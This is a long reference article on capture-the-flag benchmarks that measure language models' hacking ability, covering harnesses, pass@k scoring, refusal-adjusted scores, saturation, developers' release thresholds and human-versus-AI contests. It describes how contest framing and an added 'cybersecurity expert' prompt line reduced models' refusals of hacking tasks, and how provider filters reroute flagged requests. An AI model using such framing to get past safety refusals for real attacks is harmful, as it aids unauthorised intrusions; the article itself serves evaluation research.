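# Capture-the-flag benchmarks of language models' hacking ability, and how framing changes the results

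## What a capture-the-flag test is and what its score contains

Capture the flag (CTF) is a security exercise in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable program, website or machine to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. Submitting the correct flag counts as proof of a solution. Hackers and students have competed in CTFs since the 1990s, and AI companies and researchers now give them to large language models to measure how well the models find and exploit security flaws. The usual score is the solve rate, which is the share of challenges, or of attempts, that end with the correct flag. Companies use these rates in safety decisions. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares CTF results with the thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging how dangerous a model could be.

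The score reflects the model's skill, the number of tries it gets, and its willingness to start. That willingness may depend on whether the prompt presents the task as a game.

### Contests, formats and categories

The name comes from an outdoor game in which two teams each defend a flag and try to steal the other's. The hacker conference DEF CON has hosted a well-known computer version since 1996, according to *CTF Events*, a survey by Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) for the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The older contests kept the two-sided format. At DEF CON in 2007, each team defended its own server, which ran custom-made flawed services, and could score by breaking into a rival's server and reading a secret token, according to a flyer reproduced in *DefCon CTF 2007 Overview*. In this format, called attack-defence, teams have to patch their services while keeping them running,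 because the rules typically withhold points for a service that is offline.

The more common format, jeopardy, is named after the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Organisers post a board of separate challenges, each worth points, and teams solve them in almost any order without interfering with one another. The Order of the Overflow, which used to run the DEF CON contest, credits that contest with introducing the jeopardy board. In *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges*, Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues (2020) counted 969 events on the listing site CTFtime between 2012 and October 2020, of which 86% were jeopardy contests and 12% were attack-defence.

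Well before language models could compete, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a tournament for automated systems. In its *Cyber Grand Challenge* in August 2016, seven systems played each other for 96 rounds over about nine hours. Tests of language models mostly borrow from the jeopardy format instead, because a stand-alone challenge needs no opponent, a program can check the answer, and another laboratory can rerun the challenge later. The five main categories of challenge differ in what the solver starts with.

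| Category | What the solver receives | How the flag comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Web | The address of a website with a security flaw | Exploiting the flaw so that the site returns the flag |
| Cryptography | An encrypted message, or access to a faulty encryption service | Breaking the encryption or recovering the key |
| Reverse engineering | A compiled program, usually without its source code | Working out what the program does, sometimes altering it so that it prints the flag |
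| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | Network access to a running program, sometimes with a copy of it | Sending input that makes the program misbehave |
| Forensics | A damaged or unfamiliar file, a disk image or recorded network traffic | Identifying the format and extracting the hidden data |

Most contests add a miscellaneous category for more playful puzzles. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider jeopardy contests in general more game-like than attack-defence contests and less representative of realistic security work, though they think a careful choice of challenges can largely make up for this. Švábenský and colleagues searched 15,963 published solutions for the topics of a standard cybersecurity curriculum and found plenty of cryptography and network security but little on the human side, such as social engineering. A high CTF score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could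 persuade an employee to reveal a password.

### A toy puzzle

Suppose a cryptography challenge consists of one line, IMEJ{QESFVEPEW}, and a note that a short repeating key shifted each letter forward in the alphabet and left the brackets unchanged. Under the contest rules, every flag has the form FLAG{...}.

The solver can work backwards from the known beginning. I stands for F, three letters earlier, so the first shift is 3. M stands for L, a shift of 1, and E stands for A, a shift of 4. J stands for G, which is a shift of 3 again and suggests that the key is three numbers that repeat. Continuing inside the brackets with shifts of 1, 4, 3 and so on turns Q into P, E into A and S into P, and eventually produces PAPERBOAT. The solver submits FLAG{PAPERBOAT} and gets the points.

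Janse van Rensburg and Baker explain that organisers standardise the flag format so that solvers know when they have succeeded and no judge has to rule on the answer. In this puzzle the format also helped the solver a good deal by giving away four letters of the message, and the note named the type of cipher. Someone who intercepted a real message would have neither clue and could not be sure that the message could be broken at all.

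A solver who has recovered PAPERBO can guess the rest instead of solving for it, so random strings make safer flags than words. A correct flag shows that the solver obtained the string, but not how. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) audits transcripts to examine how agents obtained their flags.

### From prompt to automatic check

A language model only reads and writes text. To take a CTF test it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, a prompt, memory and rules for stopping. Model and harness together make an agent. The harness that Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, describe works in a loop:

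1. The harness sends the model a prompt with the goal, the address of the target and a list of any files that come with the challenge.
2. The model writes a response that includes one action, a command for a Linux machine stocked with security tools.
3. The harness runs the command and captures the output, such as the contents of a file or an error message.
4. The harness adds that output to the model's memory, which holds the original prompt and the last three responses with their outputs, and the model picks its next command.
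5. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the maximum number of rounds.
6. A program compares the answer with the stored flag and records 1 or 0.

In one of their tasks, the target is a website whose login asks for a one-time code. The agent receives the site's source code, which contains two weaknesses that it must find and then exploit on a running copy of the site. The source code contains a dummy flag, and the real one is only on the running site, so the agent can't solve the task just by reading the files.

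Small differences in the rules can change a result. Zhang and colleagues' checker also awards the point if the real flag appears in a command's output, even if the model never submits it. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) gave models one tool for checking a flag and another for giving up, and counted a run as a failure if the model did not use the checking tool correctly. A model that printed the flag but never submitted it would score 1 under the first set of rules and 0 under the second.

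All-or-nothing scoring also gives no credit for partial progress, so Zhang and colleagues break each task into questions that lead up to the flag. In a sample run on the login task, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the flag, but named the wrong file when asked where the login weakness was. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) likewise give credit for checkpoints reached along the way, and they keep a full record of each run for later analysis.

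Every harness limits the number of rounds and the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt (its token budget), among other things. OpenAI therefore describes its CTF results as probable lower bounds. Better elicitation, meaning work on prompts, tools and budgets to bring out a model's full ability, could raise the results substantially.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

The same model on the same challenge may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so testers repeat the attempt. They often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the standard way to estimate it. The tester runs n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c successes and computes

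pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. One minus that share is the chance that a group includes a success, and the score for a whole benchmark is the average over its challenges.

OpenAI ran 16 attempts per challenge for its gpt-oss models and reported pass@12. If one of the 16 attempts at a challenge succeeds, pass@1 is 1 − 15/16 = 0.0625, while pass@12 is 1 − C(15, 12)/C(16, 12) = 1 − 455/1,820 = 0.75. The same transcripts yield 6% or 75% depending on k, so one company's pass@1 score is not comparable with another's pass@12 score. The difference was also large for the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested, which solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

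Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed success rate, is biased. With one success in 16 attempts and k = 12, it gives 0.54 instead of 0.75. Their own formula is unbiased, but it is coarse when the number of attempts, n, is only slightly larger than k. In the same example, no successes would give 0 and two would give 0.95, so one lucky run can raise a challenge's score from 0 to 0.75. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives two conditions for the formula, that the attempts are independent and that n is reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples for values of k up to 100. For a CTF agent, independence means that each attempt starts on a fresh machine with no notes from earlier ones. Averaging over a hundred or so challenges evens out some of the luck, but the estimate for any one challenge stays rough.

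The appropriate k depends on the question. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of the best of k samples, as picked by an oracle who already knows the tests. In a CTF, the flag check serves as the oracle. An intruder generally knows when a break-in has worked, so a high k is a fair guide to what a patient attacker could achieve with a model when failed attempts have few consequences. Pass@1 is a better guide when a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

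### Attempting and solving

A model may miss a flag because it could not solve the challenge, or because it never tried. A refusal is a failure to attempt the task on safety grounds. Sometimes the model itself declines; sometimes a provider filter, a separate classifier run by the company that serves the model, blocks the request or passes it to a weaker model. If refusals count as failures, the solve rate is a product:

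solve rate = chance of attempting × chance of solving once attempted

This can affect how models rank. In an invented example, Model A attempts every challenge and solves half, for a solve rate of 50%. Model B attempts 60% of the challenges and solves 80% of those, for a solve rate of 48%. Model A ranks higher, although Model B solves a much larger share of the challenges it attempts.

B solved 48 of 100 challenges and declined 40. Its 80% solve rate on the 60 it attempted may not reflect its ability on the full set, because the challenges it declined may be unlike the ones it accepted. It could have solved anywhere from none to all of those 40, so its solve rate without refusals could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. To narrow the range, a tester has to get the model to attempt the rest, for instance by using a version trained not to refuse.

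Repeated attempts complicate this further, because their effect depends on whether the model declines at random or always declines the same challenges. Suppose B declines 40% of the time and has an 80% chance of solving any challenge it tries, so its pass@1 is 48%. If it declines at random, it will find nearly every flag within twelve attempts at each challenge. If it always declines the same challenges, it can't find more than 60% of the flags, however many attempts it gets.

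Developers sometimes publish both figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a score of 48.44% on a biology troubleshooting test, or 63.46% after adjusting for refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the same model, defines its own corrected score as the share of correct answers among the questions the model didn't refuse. If OpenAI's adjustment works the same way, the model attempted about 76% of the questions.

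A model scores zero whether it refuses a task or gives up on it, so telling the two apart requires reading the transcripts. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, 38% to 53% of failures among the three models that solved anything came from giving up or returning no answer, but the researchers saw no model decline on ethical grounds.

### What a contest framing conveys

Shao and colleagues took the absence of refusals as a sign that the models understood the educational context of CTFs. That may be right, but every model in their experiment received the contest wording, so there was no comparison without it. The wording is an example of framing, which is how the prompt or surroundings present the nature, purpose and reality of a task to a model while the technical problem stays the same. A contest framing can give a model information, permission and a belief about whether the task is real. The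 rest of this reference distinguishes between these three.

Designers plant a vulnerability in each capture-the-flag target, so a solution exists. A solver who knows this has good reason to keep looking after ten failures, while someone examining ordinary software may be searching for a flaw that isn't there. Knowing that a solution exists should mainly affect a model's chance of solving a challenge once it has started.

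Permission means that the target's owner has authorised the attack. It most directly affects whether a model attempts the task. Permission covers only certain systems, which security testers call the scope. Organisers of attack-defence contests usually isolate the targets on a private network, but Janse van Rensburg and Baker note that participants must still take care to attack only systems that are in scope.

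A model may believe that the target is a mock-up, so nobody can be harmed. This belief could make the model more willing to begin. It could also make the model less careful once it has started, since a model that mistakes a live server for a mock-up has little reason to check before acting.

A jeopardy contest normally supplies all three at once, but other settings may supply only some of them. Janse van Rensburg and Baker describe contests in which participants hunt for unknown flaws in real, widely used software. The contestants have permission to look but no assurance that there is anything to find. A security firm hired to test a hospital's network also has permission, but could do real damage. Researchers can easily create the reverse case in a laboratory with a prompt that describes a criminal raid on a company that exists only inside the test machine. Such an attack is unauthorised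 but could not harm anyone.

Shao and colleagues' prompt combines all of these. It casts the model as "a top CTF player", specifies the format of the flag, gives the challenge's category and point value, and describes a Linux container with access to a challenge server. If such a prompt led to a higher solve rate than a plain request to break into the same server, any of its elements could be the cause. To find out which, an experimenter would have to keep the technical problem fixed, change one element at a time, and record attempts separately from solutions.

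## Fixed challenge sets and the scores reported on them

A fixed challenge set gives every model the same problems. Researchers have mostly built these sets by collecting challenges from past human contests and repackaging them so that they still run. A model then attempts the challenges in place of a human contestant.

### Three sets from human contests

InterCode-CTF is the easiest of the well-known sets. Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Language Agents as Hackers*, after collecting and checking 100 tasks by hand. The tasks require skills such as reverse engineering, forensics and binary exploitation, and all come from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. Zhang and colleagues note that Yang's team needed an average of only 3.5 minutes to solve one. Yang and colleagues still concluded that the models of the time had rudimentary security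 knowledge and could not complete multi-step tasks without further help.

An InterCode task gives the model its target. The model doesn't have to find one, move between machines or hide from a defender, all of which a real intruder usually has to do.

Shao and colleagues built NYU CTF Bench from university-level challenges written for CSAW, New York University's annual security contest. They started with 568 challenges and confirmed that 200, dating from 2017 to 2023, still worked. Older challenges often depend on outdated software, so the researchers stored the challenge servers in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Each challenge is worth between 1 and 500 points, depending on how difficult its creators judged it to be.

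Cybench is much smaller and aims for professional-level difficulty. Zhang and colleagues took 17 of its 40 tasks from a contest run by the company Hack The Box, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from GlacierCTF and two from a Hong Kong government contest. They looked for recent contests with working code and good published solutions. For each task, they wrote a script to confirm that it can still be solved. They also read the agents' runs and closed at least two unintended routes to a flag.

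NYU CTF Bench and Cybench cover the same categories in very different proportions.

| Category | NYU CTF Bench (200 challenges) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 (26%) | 16 (40%) |
| Reverse engineering | 51 (25.5%) | 6 (15%) |
| Binary exploitation | 39 (19.5%) | 2 (5%) |
| Web | 19 (9.5%) | 8 (20%) |
| Forensics | 15 (7.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| Miscellaneous | 24 (12%) | 4 (10%) |

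A model that could solve only cryptography tasks could score 40% on Cybench and 26% on NYU CTF Bench. Cybench has only two binary exploitation tasks, so it offers little evidence about how well a model can take over a running program.

Both sets also leave out large parts of a real intrusion. Shao and colleagues omitted incident response, in which contestants deal with a simulated security breach, because those challenges are harder to validate, so their set barely covers defence. In Cybench, the prompt gives the target's address, and the target has no defenders. Some Cybench tasks involve flaws from real, published software, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a CTF challenge typically demonstrates one skill in isolation, while a real attack may chain several flaws.

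The first published Cybench scores were also obtained with a prompt that gave the models some explicit permission to hack. After running into refusals in early trials, Zhang and colleagues told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert doing a challenge to assess a system's vulnerabilities. With that line in place, only Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused on ethical grounds, and they did so rarely.

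Partial credit can reflect how often a model answers as well as how accurate its answers are. When Zhang and colleagues broke the tasks into questions, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o only 28.7%. Most of the gap arose because o1-preview submitted answers to 78% of the questions, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The answers they did submit were about equally accurate, at 60% for o1-preview and 58% for GPT-4o. Despite its lower score on the questions, GPT-4o captured more of the final flags in this mode (17.5% against 10%).

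### First-solve time as a measure of difficulty

Points reflect how hard a challenge's author expected it to be. Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure based on contestants' performance, so they used first-solve time, the time from a challenge's release to the first correct flag from any team. Contests often reward the first team to solve a challenge, which gives teams a reason to hurry. First-solve times in Cybench range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a 747-fold difference.

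First-solve time predicted the models' results well in the 2024 experiments. Without the guiding questions, at least one model solved 73% of the tasks with a first-solve time of up to 11 minutes, and no model solved any task with a longer first-solve time.

The individual times are less reliable than they look. Hack The Box did not publish first-solve times, so Zhang and colleagues copied the timestamps of the eight teams that finished every challenge and took the earliest for each one. If another team solved a challenge sooner but never completed the set, the recorded time is too long. The Hong Kong contest had no automatic record of solve times. Its organisers announced the first solutions to one task, a website login with a one-time code, 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. A second batch of challenges had come out at the four-hour mark, and the researchers recorded 52 minutes because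 they guessed that this easy-rated task belonged to it.

That guess matters because GPT-4o's best result in the first set of guided runs was solving this login task, which has a first-solve time of 52 minutes. Cybench's public leaderboard lists the hardest task each model has solved, so one doubtful first-solve time can determine how difficult a task a model appears able to solve.

First-solve time is the fastest result among all the teams, so it is likely to be shorter when more teams take part, much as pass@k rises with k. The Hack The Box contest had 4,493 teams and GlacierCTF had 831, so a first-solve time of one hour may not indicate the same difficulty in both. The clock also starts when the organisers release a challenge, which may be well before any good team opens it, so a first-solve time of ten hours does not necessarily mean ten hours of skilled work.

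Tasks that are hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) groups the Cybench tasks into easy, medium and hard by human solving times. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved none of the medium tasks and 12.5% of the hard ones. Meta suggests that some hard tasks may suit a model better than some medium ones. But the percentages imply that there were only eight hard tasks, so Maverick solved only one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed the expected order, solving nine easy tasks, two medium ones and no hard ones. Human solving times still predict difficulty for models reasonably well across a whole set, but poorly for any single task.

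### Flags compared with quizzes

Shao and colleagues prefer CTF tasks to multiple-choice questions, which would test security knowledge with less effort, because a solver has to carry out a procedure in a working system, not just recognise the right answer. The automatic check and the stored containers make the tasks easy to repeat, although published solutions can end up in a model's training data.

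The argument for practical tests assumes that a model can know about hacking without being skilled at it. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, set out to measure both knowledge and skill in one framework. They work at Alias Robotics, a company in Spain, and two of the models they tested, alias0 and alias1, are the company's own.

CAIBench combines existing and new tests in five categories: jeopardy challenges, attack-defence contests, simulated networks, knowledge quizzes and the protection of personal data. Nearly all of its more than 10,000 items are quiz questions. The practical part has 117 jeopardy challenges, most of them from earlier sets such as Cybench, plus 14 challenges on simulated networks and ten machines for attack-defence matches. The jeopardy challenges include 27 on robots, such as warehouse vehicles and industrial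 arms. Alias1, the only model with a reported score on the robot challenges, solved six of them, mostly the simpler ones.

The attack-defence matches also test defence, which the older sets largely leave out. Two teams receive identical vulnerable services, and each team has one agent to attack and one to defend. A team earns 100 points for an ordinary user's flag and 200 for the administrator's, plus 13 points for every round in which its own service stays up. A program checks the services every 60 seconds, and teams lose points for breaking them. Each match lasts only 20 minutes, and the opponents are other AI agents. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues say they cannot yet guarantee that their results carry over to real security jobs.

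The paper's main conclusion is that security knowledge does not imply an ability to attack or defend. It summarises the results as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution. Those ranges are approximate. GPT-5, for example, scored 61% on one of the quizzes and 60% on the simulated networks. The scales also differ, which weakens the comparison. A model can gain marks on a multiple-choice quiz by guessing. In a match between two teams, at most one can win, so the average win rate can't exceed 50% however skilled the teams are.

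Comparing models with one another gives better evidence for the claim.

| Model | CyberMetric quiz | SecEval quiz | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% |

The four models scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, yet the best solved three times as many Cybench tasks as the worst. Alias0 beat alias1 by six points on SecEval but solved less than half as many challenges.

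Meta, which had no stake in CAIBench, reported results that support the same conclusion. Of the four models in its report, Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on a quiz of hazardous security knowledge, with 70.5%, but solved the fewest Cybench tasks, seven of 40. Gpt-oss-120b had the lowest quiz score, 61.4%, and solved the most tasks, 11. These results show that a quiz is a poor way to find out which models can use what they know to attack. They don't show that knowledge is unimportant, because all four models know a good deal about security. The evidence on defence is weaker, because the results of CAIBench's matches depend on both attack and defence.

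### Scores since 2024

The first scores on these sets were very low. Shao and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. GPT-4 did best, and its results by category work out to ten of the 200 challenges solved. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved eight each, and two open models, Mixtral and LLaMA, solved none.

Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on the challenges from the 2022 CSAW final, beating the median human team's 1,321, but scored zero on the 2023 final. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 contest took place after the model's training data ended, which raises the possibility that the model had seen some of the 2022 solutions.

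Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on Cybench in 2024, solving seven of the 40 tasks with one attempt at each. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar challenges, the standard error of that 17.5% score is √(0.175 × 0.825 / 40), or about 6 points. GPT-4o solved five tasks, and a gap of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model as of April 2026, had a 100% success rate on a 35-task subset of Cybench, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter of the model's system card. Anthropic left out the other five tasks because of infrastructure constraints. The table also includes the summary's scores for three earlier Claude models and results from other testers.

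| Model | Tester | Tasks | Attempts and scoring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | One attempt | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | One attempt | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | One attempt | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sanz-Gómez and colleagues | 35 | pass@1 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sanz-Gómez and colleagues | 35 | pass@1 | 46% |
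| gpt-oss-120b | Meta | 40 | pass@10 | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 35 | pass@1 from 30 trials | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 35 | pass@1 from 30 trials | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 35 | pass@1 from 30 trials | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 35 | pass@1 from 10 trials | 100% |

The omitted tasks can't explain the rise. Even if Mythos Preview had failed all five, it would have solved 35 of 40, or 87.5%. The harness may explain some of it, because Zhang and colleagues allowed only 15 rounds per task and later testers could allow more. But when Zhang's team tried four harnesses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores were all between 15% and 20%, so most of the improvement probably came from the models.

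Comparisons between testers are much less reliable. Gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5% with ten attempts at each task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46% with one, so the difference in attempts alone probably makes the gap between the models look smaller than it is. The testers also used different harnesses and, in some cases, different subsets of the tasks.

### Saturation and the tests that replaced CTFs

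A benchmark is saturated when leading models solve nearly all of it and it no longer distinguishes between them. Cybench reached that point with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which both scored 100% but are not equally capable. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

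Saturation also made it harder to compare different companies' models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid a large gap in their ability to develop exploits (working attacks on a known flaw). Harder tests published later revealed the gap.

Whether a challenge set is saturated depends on which models are tested on it. Meta published its report in May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the four models in it solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of Cybench. Meta took this as a sign of the limits of frontier models, but its comparison included only models whose weights anyone can download. Cybench was still hard enough to measure those models, though no longer the strongest ones.

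Researchers also use the word "saturated" loosely. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues apply it to their 23-challenge beginners' set, although the best model solved 75% of the challenges and the weakest 45%, which leaves plenty of room to tell models apart.

Developers have responded by dropping the easier tests. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it no longer reported results on high-school challenges because they were too easy to be informative about risk, but it still reported college and professional ones. Anthropic has gone further and left out Cybench. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards, includes four other tests of cyber capability. The company also retired CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, because it was saturated. Anthropic reported the same four tests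 and one more for the earlier Claude Opus 5, again without Cybench.

The replacements use flaws in real software instead of puzzles. ExploitBench, for instance, has 41 vulnerabilities from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an attack. Lee and Brumley, who created the test, divided this work into 16 steps, each with its own flag, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes. Success can still be checked automatically, as in a CTF, but the model also gets credit for partial progress. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.8 of the 16 flags in uninterrupted attempts. It reached the final step in 222 of 410 runs, counting both those attempts and a second set in which the harness urged it to keep going.

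Harder tests can saturate quickly too. Anthropic and Mozilla built one around flaws in Firefox 147, with some of the browser's defences removed. Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of trials, Mythos 5 in 88.4% and Mythos 5.1 in 98%. That leaves almost no room to measure improvement in later models such as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 and describes as better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

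### How developers use the scores in release decisions

A company needs to compare a model's CTF score with something else to judge whether the model is safe to release, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have chosen different comparisons.

OpenAI compares its models with a fixed threshold. For gpt-oss, it compared pass@12 scores on more than 100 public challenges with the level that the company's Preparedness Framework calls "High" capability. An in-house expert sorted the challenges by the skill they required. The college and professional challenges had to involve at least two linked exploitation steps and could not be solvable by copying textbook examples.

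Because anyone can download and retrain gpt-oss, OpenAI also simulated an attacker who does so. It trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on high-school and college challenges, among others, and let it browse the web with known solution pages blocked. OpenAI left this version out of the college results because it had trained on those challenges. On the professional challenges, this version scored three points below o3, which OpenAI had already released. No model completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below "High" even after this training.

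Meta asked whether releasing its Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about code, would add to the risk already posed by downloadable models. It gave that model and three rivals ten 15-minute attempts at each task and reported pass@10, reasoning that attackers can usually try more than once.

Meta's Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench tasks, while the three models it was compared with solved between 7 and 11. It solved 1 of 12 private binary exploitation challenges, and the others solved 1 or 2. None of the four models fully broke into any of 10 practice machines from Hack The Box, even though Meta told them what kinds of vulnerability to look for and gave them the answer to any step they failed. Meta rated the Code World Model's risk "moderate" and released it.

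The comparison makes sense for an open release, but the scores may be misleading. Meta noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge instead of using their tools, possibly because of safety training. If gpt-oss-120b did this, its score was too low, and the Code World Model looks more dangerous by comparison than it is. If the Code World Model did it, its own score understates the risk, because a user could recover the missing ability by retraining it. Meta did not test such retraining because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI tested the same risk directly with its specially trained version. Meta also acknowledges that its challenges only partly represent a company network with monitoring, access controls and people who respond to an attack.

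Anthropic uses its results to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. Tier 1 models can give meaningful technical help with known attack techniques, while Tier 2 models can run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but judged that it was getting closer to Tier 2, so it added safeguards before releasing the model to the public as Fable 5.1. Weaker results can justify lighter restrictions. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of the earlier Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5.

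Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's capabilities with all safeguards off. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but the provider filter triggered consistently in every cyber capability test, and on most interfaces flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore expects Fable 5.1 to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and does not publish separate scores for it. The Mythos score shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the Opus 4.8 score is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

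## Contests entered by both people and AI systems

Live contests can correct two weaknesses of fixed challenge sets. Organisers write new challenges for each event, so the solutions should not be in a model's training data, and hundreds or thousands of human teams attempt the same challenges at the same time. If several AI teams enter, the results also show how much performance depends on who built the agent. However, contests are less controlled, because entrants choose their own models, budgets and amount of human help, and nobody can rerun the event.

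### Palisade Research's two contests

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two contests from March 2025 in which their organisation, Palisade Research, ran a track for AI teams on the Hack The Box platform. The first, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. To make entry easy for AI teams, the organisers chose challenges that an agent could solve without connecting to another machine. They set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's existing agents would solve about half of them.

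The AI teams did much better than that. Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges, a fifth solved 18 and the other two solved 14. The best was CAI, made by Alias Robotics, the company behind CAIBench. It came 20th of 403 registered teams. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so CAI finished directly behind them. The contest was too easy to show how far apart the best people and the best agents were. The one challenge that no AI team solved was also the hardest for people, and only about 14% of the human teams solved it.

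Cyber Apocalypse, held a week later, was harder and much larger, with 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. Two AI teams entered four agents between them. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the challenges required a connection to another machine, and Palisade had not built its harness for that.

CAI's final place reflects how briefly it competed. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cybersecurity AI* that they stopped the agent after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, while the human teams continued for days.

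Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate AI's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that AI solves half the time. The method comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hack The Box records when participants first open a challenge's files or start its server, and when they submit the flag. The researchers used these times and the record of which challenges AI solved to fit a curve for AI's chance of success. The curve falls to 50% at about one hour of work for a median participant. The figure is 1.3 hours when based on the top 1% of human teams, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Stronger teams should be faster, so the longer time probably reflects how rough the estimate is.

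Measuring from when someone opens a challenge is better than using first-solve time, which is measured from the challenge's release. But only people who found the flag have a finishing time, so the times for hard challenges come from the more capable participants. CAI also stopped early, leaving unsolved some challenges that it might have solved with more time. Both problems would make the estimate too low, while meals and sleep during a five-day contest would make it too high.

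The figure is also out of date. In a 2026 study, Lyptus Research estimated a horizon of roughly three hours of expert time for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Each model was limited to two million tokens, and a higher limit might have produced a longer horizon.

### The case for crowdsourcing

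Petrov and Volkov want policymakers and AI companies to pay outside teams to compete to get the best performance from a model. They argue that a single tester's assumptions can hide what a model can do, and they cite older benchmarks on which later researchers scored far higher by using better agents. The prize pool for AI vs. Humans was only $7,500.

That contest gives their argument mixed support. The agent that Palisade had used to set the difficulty solved 14 challenges. CAI's developers, who had spent about 500 hours on their design, solved 19, as did an individual who had spent 17 hours. But Palisade also solved 19 using Claude Code, Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent, with a prompt for CTF challenges. An in-house team that tried both of Palisade's agents would have reached the same total without outsiders.

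At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent, so a report based only on Palisade's own agents would have badly understated what AI could do.

Crowdsourced results also depend on who takes part. Palisade invited nine security startups, three groups of researchers and two leading AI companies to AI vs. Humans. Two of the 14 accepted, neither of them a startup. Alias Robotics and several individuals also volunteered. The results therefore show what some capable teams achieved, but a team with a better agent may not have entered.

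### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box organised a larger comparison in November 2025, a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid with one event for AI teams and another for human-only teams. Both events used the same 36 challenges across nine areas of security. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 120 AI teams and 958 human teams that attempted at least one challenge.

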